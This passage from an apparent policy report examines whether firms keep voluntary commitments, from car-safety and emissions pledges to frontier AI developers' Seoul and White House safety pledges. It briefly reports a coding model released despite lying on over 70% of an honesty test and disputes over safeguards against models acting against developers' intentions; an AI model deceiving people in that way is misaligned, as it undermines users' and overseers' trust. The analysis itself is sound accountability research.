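In both cases, the regulator relied on the company to report its own noncompliance. Microsoft reported that the screen was in place when it was not. Southwest promptly reported its first failure, but the FAA then relied on the airline's claim that it had corrected the problem. The FAA needed independent evidence most at that point, because Southwest could avoid a penalty if the FAA accepted its disclosure.

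Both failures can happen to an honest company. Nothing in the Commission's announcement of the fine suggests that Microsoft knew its reports were wrong. If a company doesn't know that it has broken a promise, more frequent reports won't help unless it also has to check where the breach would show. A requirement to attach a dated recording of the screen on the newest version of Windows would probably have exposed the mistake, because somebody would have had to make the recording.

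Regulators still have good reasons to use self-reporting. Alan Davis, a competition lawyer at Pinsent Masons, noted that monitoring takes regulators a lot of time and money, so they rely heavily on companies' reports. The FAA also maintains that voluntary disclosure reveals safety problems it might not otherwise discover. If the agency fined every airline that admitted a mistake, airlines would have a reason to stop looking for mistakes.

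A regulator can keep this benefit by rewarding the report and checking the correction separately. The FAA could have waived the penalty for the missed inspections on condition that Southwest grounded the aircraft immediately and that another inspector saw the inspection records before any of the planes flew again. After the Microsoft case, Almunia promised a similar change, saying the Commission would design its monitoring more strictly. He mentioned independent trustees and the vigilance of competitors as ways to check what companies report.

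But a second person helps only if that person is independent and has the power to act. The FAA's principal inspector was outside the airline and could ground its aircraft, but he let the problem continue. The whistleblowers were more willing to object but could not make the FAA act. Regulators should therefore give staff a way to challenge a decision to close a case without going through the person who made it.

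### A model tracking entry

A tracker can avoid many of these mistakes by recording eight facts about each commitment. The table shows how this could look for two of OpenAI's promises to the Canadian regulators. The actions and due dates come from those promises. The named managers, evidence, verifiers and grounds for closure are suggestions, and in several respects they go beyond what OpenAI agreed to.

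| Field | Notice for signed-out users | Controls on retired datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Before the first prompt, tell signed-out web users that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them, and advise them not to share sensitive information | Report on controls that keep retired datasets out of active model development, respect people's legal rights over the data, and keep reviewing whether to retain it |
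| Owner | A named product manager at OpenAI | A named manager responsible for training data |
| Due date | 6 August 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| Evidence | Dated recordings of ChatGPT opened in Canada without signing in | OpenAI's report, access logs and a list of the datasets used in recent training |
| Verifier | A regulator's employee, who opens the site independently | An outside auditor, who reports directly to the regulators |
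| Status | Date passed, delivery unconfirmed | Date passed, delivery unconfirmed |
| Changes to the date | None announced | None announced |
| Grounds for closure | The notice contains the promised information and appears in every test, including one after a major redesign | The auditor finds no retired dataset in a sample of training runs, and confirms that OpenAI handles people's requests and retention reviews as described |

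The owner of a commitment should be an individual, because a regulator that writes to "OpenAI" may get an answer from someone who has never worked on the notice. The owner should not also verify that the commitment was met. At the regulator, the official who negotiates a commitment should not be the one who decides whether to close it.

The status field needs separate entries for "reported complete" and "verified complete", like FDA's "submitted" and "fulfilled". It should also keep showing that a delivery was late after the firm delivers. If OpenAI added the notice on 20 September, the entry should still show that the notice was 45 days late after the regulator verified it.

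A firm may have a good reason to move a deadline. The tracker should keep the original date and add the new one, the reason, and the name of whoever agreed to the change.

The regulator should write down the grounds for closure when it accepts the commitment. If it waits until the deadline, officials who want to finish the case may be tempted to accept whatever evidence the firm has produced by then. It should also record the date of each successful test and the product version tested. A promise with no end date, such as DeepSeek's warning banner, should never be closed, so its entry needs a date for the next test.

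## When do firms keep voluntary commitments with distant deadlines?

In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new American cars by September 2022, and by the official count all of them did. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and they missed by about 14 grams. Neither pledge carried a fine. The braking pledge was fairly easy to meet and within each company's control, and a public table showed every company's progress. Research on other industries suggests that firms also keep their promises more often when a regulator is already watching them closely.

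### A simple model of the incentive

A firm gains by missing a commitment if:

saving > (chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty) + expected loss of reputation

Suppose a firm would save $10 million by missing a commitment. It thinks the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing and, if it notices, a 40% chance of collecting a $24 million penalty, equal to the maximum in Boeing's 2015 settlement. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × $24 million = $4.8 million. The firm expects to gain by missing the commitment unless it thinks the damage to its reputation would cost more than $5.2 million.

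The regulator could close the gap with a penalty of more than $50 million. Detecting every failure wouldn't quite be enough, since it would raise the expected penalty only to $9.6 million. Penalizing every failure it detected would raise the expected penalty to $12 million, even if the regulator still detected only half of all failures. In this example, the regulator's main weakness is that it often doesn't penalize failures it knows about.

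A distant deadline weakens the threat. Suppose the backstop has a 20% chance each year of disappearing, perhaps because a new government drops the policy. The chance that it survives three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the expected penalty falls from $4.8 million to about $2.5 million. It would be $1.3 million after six years, the length of the braking pledge, and about $0.5 million after ten years, the length of the CO2 pledge.

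But delay can also make a promise cheaper to keep. If sensor prices fell enough that missing the commitment in three years would save the firm only $2 million, the firm would do better to keep it, even with the weakened penalty.

The model leaves out a lot. Some managers keep promises because they believe in them or think that breaking one is wrong. Some firms try and fail, and a larger penalty doesn't help if the task is impossible. The model also treats a firm as one person, although its managers may have different interests.

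It also doesn't cover promises that a whole industry makes to avoid a new law. If the industry fails to keep its promise, the law applies to every firm, but each firm keeps what it saved by doing less. Suppose a law would cost a carmaker $30 million, and the carmaker's own failure to keep the promise would raise the chance of that law by three percentage points. The expected cost of failing is only $0.9 million, so the carmaker may do little and hope that its competitors do enough.

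### The braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and brakes if the driver doesn't. The 20 automakers negotiated the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. The companies sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016).

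The carmakers promised to make the system standard on "virtually all" cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds when loaded. NHTSA (2016) explained in a fact sheet that each company would publish its commitment letter and an annual progress report. The magazine publisher Consumer Reports agreed to help monitor the carmakers. The fact sheet mentioned no penalty for missing the date.

In the first year's figures, NHTSA listed companies from Tesla, at 99.8% of its vehicles, down to Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover, at zero. The second count, in NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*, found that about half of all the vehicles had the system, up from less than a third. The yearly tables show how unevenly the companies moved towards the target of 95%:

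| Production year ending 31 August | Carmakers that had reached 95% | Carmakers below 50% | General Motors | Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 14 | 20% | 6% |
| 2018 | 2 | 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 2019 | 4 | 5 | 29% | 10% |
| 2020 | 10 | 5 | 47% | 14% |
| 2021 | 12 | 1 | 58% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15 | 0 | 73% | 96% |
| 2023 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 96%, carried over from 2022 |

Carmakers' progress in the middle years was a poor guide to whether they would meet the pledge. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) noted that the pledge had no interim milestones and named five companies with "some catching up to do". All five met the pledge. Fiat Chrysler went from 14% to 96% in two years, and General Motors gained 25 percentage points in the last year alone. Carmakers usually add equipment when they redesign a model, which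 may explain these jumps.

Some of the zeros were also misleading. Jaguar Land Rover reported 0% four years in a row, although Consumer Reports found that some form of automatic emergency braking was standard on 62% of its 2019 models. The company hadn't reported that its systems met the terms of the pledge. Anyone relying on the official table could have concluded that none of the cars had the technology as standard, when the problem was one of certification or performance.

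The announcement said that the cars would have the system by 1 September 2022, but IIHS judged success over the production year that began that day. This gave firms little extra time. General Motors averaged 98% over those twelve months, so it must have been fitting the system to nearly all its cars soon after the year began. The dates could still confuse a casual reader, because NHTSA's 2020 update gave the target as 31 August 2023.

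A larger weakness of the final count is that companies could stop reporting once they reached 95%. In IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), the percentages for BMW, Tesla, Toyota and Stellantis come from earlier reports. A company can slip back after meeting the target, as Honda did in 2022 when supply problems reduced its share from 96% to 93%, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The four companies probably kept fitting the brakes, but those earlier figures don't prove that they did so in the deadline year.

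The standard for heavier trucks was even more lenient. In 2016 the companies promised to install the system on virtually all trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds by September 2025. By 2023 IIHS described the test as equipping 95% of a company's entire production, including heavier trucks. General Motors already passed this test because it made so many lighter vehicles, even though it had equipped only 6% of its heavier trucks.

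### How much did the carmakers promise?

The carmakers met the target partly because the required performance was low. Braking systems were tested on a track at 12 mph and 25 mph. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both, so one that slowed a car from 12 mph to 2 mph qualified even if it did nothing at 25 mph. Systems didn't have to detect pedestrians.

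The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the deal a "safety sellout". Critics also objected that regulators and companies had negotiated in private. Records showed a more lenient approach than safety advocates wanted, according to an Associated Press report excerpted in the Center for Auto Safety's *The Auto Industry Fights Against Safety*. In a letter to the regulator, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) contrasted the pledge with Europe's car safety ratings, which required a complete stop from 43.5 mph to avoid a stationary vehicle.

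Many carmakers did better than they had promised. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) reported that many of the standard systems earned the institute's top rating and many could detect pedestrians. But NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) concluded that the pledge was not enough, because the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph. About 90% of new vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking, but only about 65% of new vehicles met the tougher tests in the government's rating programme.

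Congress had ordered NHTSA in 2021 to write a binding standard. The resulting rule, issued in May 2024, requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Most carmakers would have to comply by September 2029.

Automakers kept their earlier, easier commitment but fought the stricter rule, FMVSS 127. Their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the association calls the requirement practically impossible to meet with available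 technology.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. The agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a new one, although Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking news report, described the proposal as a decision.

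### Did the pledge make a difference?

When NHTSA announced the pledge, it estimated that a rule would take three years longer, until 2025. The rule would now take effect seven years after the pledge's deadline, or nine if the agency adopts the extension, so the pledge appears to have saved far more time than NHTSA expected. However, the pledge may itself have delayed the rule by giving regulators and Congress a reason to wait, and there is no way to know when a rule would have taken effect without it.

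Carmakers were adding automatic brakes for other reasons too. Some luxury brands had nearly finished adding them by 2017. IIHS included the technology in its safety awards, Consumer Reports gave cars extra points for it, and the government added it to its own rating programme from the 2018 model year. In 2019 Consumer Reports warned that continued delay by the slowest companies would show the need for mandatory standards.

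A rough comparison suggests that the automatic braking pledge helped. NHTSA says that electronic stability control and rear-visibility technology each reached only about 70% of vehicles while the government rating programme included them but no rule required them. By the official count, automatic braking reached at least 95% of vehicles at each carmaker. The extra 25 percentage points can't all be credited to the pledge, because the technologies differ in cost and in how much buyers want them. But the companies that finished last, such as General Motors and Porsche, had shown little sign of reaching 95% without outside pressure.

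IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on research showing that automatic brakes halve rear-end crashes. To credit the pledge with these forecast reductions, one would have to subtract the crashes that automatic brakes would have prevented without it.

### The European CO2 pledge

In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that its members would cut CO2 emissions from new cars sold in the European Union to 140 grams per kilometre, roughly a quarter below the 1995 level of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises with a 2009 deadline. The Commission accepted ACEA's pledge but kept open the option of proposing a law if the industry missed the target.

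The average fell too slowly to meet the target. It was about 154 grams in 2008, according to European Environment Agency data, so the industry had delivered about 32 of the promised 46 grams, or 70% of the cut. The average includes imported cars, which makes it a close but inexact measure of ACEA's own performance. It reached 140 grams in 2010, two years late.

Unlike the American pledge, this one had an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The industry met it, but it was too easy to be much use as a warning. Cutting emissions from 186 to 165 grams in eight years takes an average of 2.6 grams a year. Getting from 165 to 140 in the remaining five would have taken 5 grams a year, almost twice the pace.

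By February 2007 the Commission had concluded that the industry would miss the target without further measures, and it announced that it would propose a law. The EU adopted one in April 2009 and phased in its fleet average of 130 grams between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. A company that exceeded it owed €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for every further gram. A carmaker that sold a million cars and missed by 10 grams would have owed €710 million.

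Average emissions then fell to about 120 grams by 2015, well below the legal target. This is weaker evidence than it seems that fines work better than pledges, because the financial crisis, fuel prices and national taxes also encouraged people to buy smaller cars, and because the figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars' real emissions exceeded their official ones by less than 10% in 2001 and by about 40% in 2015. Stronger enforcement gave carmakers a reason to do well in the test as well as to reduce emissions.

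Two differences between the car pledges probably affected the result. A carmaker decides whether to fit a braking system, but average emissions also depend on which cars people buy, and many Europeans were choosing larger and more powerful ones. The European pledge of 140 grams was also collective, with no binding targets for individual ACEA members, so a company that made little progress could blame the others or rely on them. The American tables, by contrast, publicly showed each company's progress, such as 29% for General Motors and 92% for Toyota.

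### What happens in other voluntary programmes?

Two pledges are too few to establish a general rule, and neither has a good comparison group, because almost every carmaker took part. Researchers have learned more from programmes that only some firms joined.

The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry launched in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members of the main trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. In its early years, the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not expel members for not following the codes.

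King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the plants of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that federal law requires plants to report, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and industry. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

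A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), reached an even less favourable result. It estimated that a firm's participation in Responsible Care raised its plants' toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%. But the same two economists' *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that participation reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds.

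The model at the start of this section may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company saves little by neglecting a promise to prevent one. Air pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a company could keep one promise and neglect another in the same programme, which is a good reason to judge each commitment separately.

### Does pressure from a regulator help?

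Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and committed to police themselves. They examined which of these plants later complied better with the law.

Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators frequently inspected them and their competitors, and less likely to when they had a poor compliance record. Both results fit the model, because frequent inspections raise the chance of detection and a poor record suggests that compliance is costly for the firm or that its managers don't care much about it.

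The third result doesn't fit so well. Plants were more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. A threat may attract firms that only want it to go away, or managers may take more responsibility for a promise they chose to make. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a firm's good intentions but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

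These results suggest that regulators do better to inspect the whole industry regularly than to threaten a single firm and accept its promise without checking on it afterwards. However, the study was observational, and regulators don't choose which plants to inspect at random, so heavily inspected plants may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

### Who joins?

A fair test of a voluntary programme has to account for selection, the possibility that firms that join already differed from those that didn't. Suppose ten factories order better filters in January and sign a clean-air pledge in March. By December their emissions have fallen by 40%, while those of factories that didn't sign have fallen by 10%. The pledge would appear to have caused a large improvement even if it had no effect on what the factories did.

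Selection can also make a good programme look bad. Responsible Care tended to attract firms that polluted more than others of their size and industry, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations. If these firms also find it harder to reduce pollution, a simple comparison of members with non-members will make the programme seem responsible for their slow progress. King and Lenox therefore tracked changes at each plant over time, which removes fixed differences between plants. This doesn't remove differences that change over time, such as when a firm joins because it expects trouble.

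The EPA's 33/50 programme shows that meeting a target on time doesn't prove that voluntary pledges worked. In 1991 the agency invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 joined, and total releases had halved by 1994, a year early. But that reduction included cuts by firms that never joined and, because the agency measured from 1988, cuts made before the programme existed.

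Economists disagree about how much the programme reduced releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, accounted for firms' reasons for joining and found that it reduced releases significantly. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, excluded two chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway because they damage the ozone layer, and found no reduction attributable to the programme in most industries. This suggests that firms can meet a specific target before its deadline even when the commitment itself changes little.

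### Which conditions matter?

The best evidence is that firms keep voluntary commitments when a regulator with real powers inspects them regularly. Short and Toffel's evidence for this covers many plants over a decade, and Responsible Care's poor results on pollution are consistent with it. A firm's compliance record also helps predict whether it will keep a new promise. This evidence concerns American factories, so it may apply less well to firms whose products change faster or whose regulator has little expertise.

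There is weaker evidence that firms keep promises when the action costs little, is within their control and is partly in their own interest. The braking pledge and the accident results from Responsible Care fit this pattern, and the CO2 pledge and the pollution results are what we would expect without those conditions. But these conditions also make a promise less valuable, because the firm might have done the same thing anyway.

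Publishing each firm's results plausibly helps, and outsiders now publish scores for AI companies partly in the hope that it does. The American carmakers had their individual results published and met their braking target, but they also faced safety ratings and the prospect of a law. Interim milestones, like the staged deadlines in Southwest's settlement, are a good idea in theory, but the braking pledge succeeded without any, and the CO2 pledge failed after the industry had met one. A milestone should at least require a fair share of the work.

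It is also plausible, but unproven, that a more distant deadline in itself makes firms less likely to keep a commitment. A threat that may disappear should weaken with time, as the model predicts, but none of these studies compared similar promises with short and long deadlines. The braking pledge lasted six years and the CO2 pledge ten, but they differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to the four extra years.

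## Which dated pledges have frontier AI developers made, and which have they kept?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. These frameworks set out how a company will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. About nine companies published theirs on time. xAI published only a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version. At least two of the sixteen, Mistral and Zhipu, still had no published framework in mid-2026. Anthropic later set itself dated safety goals and says it has met most of those that have come due.

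Developers set calendar dates for few of their safety pledges. More often, they promise to act before a release or once a model becomes dangerous enough, and outsiders often can't tell whether they did.

### Dates, triggers and open-ended promises

A dated pledge is the easiest kind to track because the deadline is public. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework.

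An open-ended pledge has neither a date nor a trigger. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, the Seoul signatories also promised to "invest in cybersecurity" and to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society. Almost any spending would satisfy these promises, so a tracker has little to check.

A triggered pledge falls due when a specified event occurs, and it is the hardest kind to track from outside. Some triggers are visible, such as the public release of a model, but the most important ones usually aren't. Suppose a developer promises to add strong safeguards once its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a year later it has announced no new safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the model hasn't reached that level, the company added the safeguards quietly, or it broke its promise.

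The developer also runs the tests that determine whether the trigger has occurred, and it has a reason to want a negative result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that is sharply critical of the companies.

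Even an honest developer may not know whether it has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The best record of the Seoul pledge comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It counts twenty signatories, because four more companies joined the original sixteen. The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from about the time of the Paris summit, with METR's version from December 2025:

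| Outcome | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Published a draft by about the deadline and a full version later | xAI | None |
| Published only after the deadline | None | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

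The count could be off by one or two, since METR's first list doesn't distinguish frameworks published before the summit from any published a few days after it. Some later signatories may also have had little time to publish a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added new names on 7 February 2025, just before the summit.

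IBM summarised how it already governed AI but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as partial successes would be generous, because the pledge was specifically about severe risks.

Some companies had little left to do when they signed. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the fact that it met the deadline doesn't show whether the pledge changed its behaviour. The pledge probably had more influence on companies that published shortly before the summit, though some of them might have published anyway.

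Trackers have disagreed about whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a safety framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recorded the framework as published and partly implemented (*Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2025). METR listed no framework a month later, and FLI itself reported in July 2026 that Z.ai had not published one. FLI based its 2025 sheet partly on companies' survey answers, so Z.ai may have described an internal document that outsiders could not read.

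Companies faced no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline, and the text did not name anyone to check whether they had met it. METR took on the job without any power to demand documents. It could tell which companies had published, but only because anyone can see a published document.

### Did the frameworks contain what the companies had promised?

Besides publishing a document, the companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and explain what they would do if a model approached those levels. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

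By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Cohere included neither, and xAI, Amazon and Naver included conditions for halting deployment but not development. A company could therefore meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that left out halting conditions, one of the most important parts of the pledge.

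Many of the promises were also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and found that their wording made it hard to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they had kept their commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%, which suggests that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The scores reflect a judgement about what a good framework should contain, so a low score does not show that a company broke a promise.

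### xAI's late framework

xAI's draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders. The company gave itself until May to produce a finished version, missed that date and published one in late August. Gallagher describes this as six months late, which is right if the Seoul deadline is the starting point. Measured against xAI's own later date, it was about three months late. A tracker should record both.

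The August version had one unusually clear rule, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit.

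Because the limit was a number, outsiders could compare the score with it and see that xAI needed an exception to release the model. They could not have done this with a promise to make models "sufficiently honest". But xAI still released the model, and decided for itself that the exception was reasonable. Its framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", wording that commits the company to very little.

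### Did Google and OpenAI trigger their own rules?

Google promises in its framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before answering. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had already evaluated.

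The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its test results. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for seven days people used a frontier model for which Google had published no evaluation.

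If that inference is correct, Google's first answer was misleading. But the inference rests on the timing of two releases, and a mode that spends more time reasoning can score much higher without a new underlying model. Whichever model Google used, the puzzle score is good evidence of a "material increase in performance" but weak evidence of danger, since solving abstract puzzles is not the same as helping someone make a weapon. Outsiders also don't know when Google did its additional evaluations. If it finished them before the release, it may have kept its promise to evaluate but failed to show this in time.

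OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released the same month. It was the first model the company classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

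In both disputes, the release was public, but people disagreed about whether it had triggered the promise. No outside body was responsible for settling the question before the models went on sale. By contrast, the European Commission can settle such a dispute about one of its binding commitments by issuing a decision, which the company can then challenge in court.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

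Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. (These commitments are separate from the accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026.) Among other things, the companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models from theft, and report what their models could and could not do.

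The White House commitments had no delivery dates. Companies were to start immediately and continue until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The first seven companies also limited their promises to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so a company that never built one had arguably promised nothing about the models it did sell. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

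Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it had done what an indicator described. They searched for documents that the companies had released by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

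The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, or four indicators, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

Companies scored worst on securing their model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model. The study used three indicators for this commitment, covering cybersecurity, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access. The average score was 17%, or about eight of a possible 48 points across the sixteen companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, and the other eleven companies scored zero.

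The 17% mainly measures what companies disclosed, not how many of them protect their models. A zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A developer with excellent security might reasonably keep the details from potential thieves.

The method can also score companies too high. The study relied on the companies' own statements and documents, the weaker kinds of evidence that regulators use, so a company that published a good security policy and ignored it could get full marks. The scores also do not show that the commitments changed what companies did.

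Wang and colleagues defend scoring public evidence on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. This justifies criticising companies for their silence, but not treating silence as proof of failure. A score of kept, broken or unknown would have been more accurate. It would probably have put most of the results on weight security under "unknown", which is a more useful warning to a government that might want to rely on them.

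The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months. They also recommend tailoring commitments to individual companies, since some signatories mostly did not develop their own models and so had few weights to protect.

### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. FLI sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and FLI averaged their grades.

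| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed the Seoul pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes |

The experts based these grades on an absolute standard of good practice, not on how well each company kept its promises. A company could in theory keep every promise it made and still fail because it had promised so little. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul pledge, so they could not have broken it, while Mistral signed it and did not keep it.

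The grades also depend on what FLI and its experts value. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit. FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. One indicator is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that would far surpass human abilities). Someone who disagrees with that statement would have good reason to discount that indicator.

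FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited competitors. FLI also concluded that companies' reassuring public statements were an unreliable guide to their safety practices.

The survey gives FLI information it could not otherwise get, but FLI has to trust the answers. In 2025 xAI told FLI that it had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in its framework. The following summer, FLI found no procedure at xAI connecting a breach of a risk threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI might have dropped such a procedure, but it seems more likely that it overstated what it had implemented.

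Neither Wang and colleagues nor FLI could inspect a company's security, read its unpublished test results or see every model that its staff used internally. The Seoul signatories agreed to share sensitive details with governments or other trusted bodies where publication would be too risky. A government may therefore know that a company kept a promise listed as unproven in a public tracker, or broke one that appears kept based on public information.

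### Ending a pledge by revising it

A company can also end a pledge without breaking it by changing the text before the deadline. The Seoul signatories reserved this right when they agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. An Australian firm needs the competition regulator's consent to vary an undertaking, but an AI developer can usually rewrite its own framework if its managers and board agree. Laws that give some frameworks legal force may limit this freedom.

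Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models every three months, but in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It disclosed the delay, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the extra time would prevent rushed, poorer tests, which is plausible. But the change also means that an evaluation can finish almost three months after the old deadline and still be on time.

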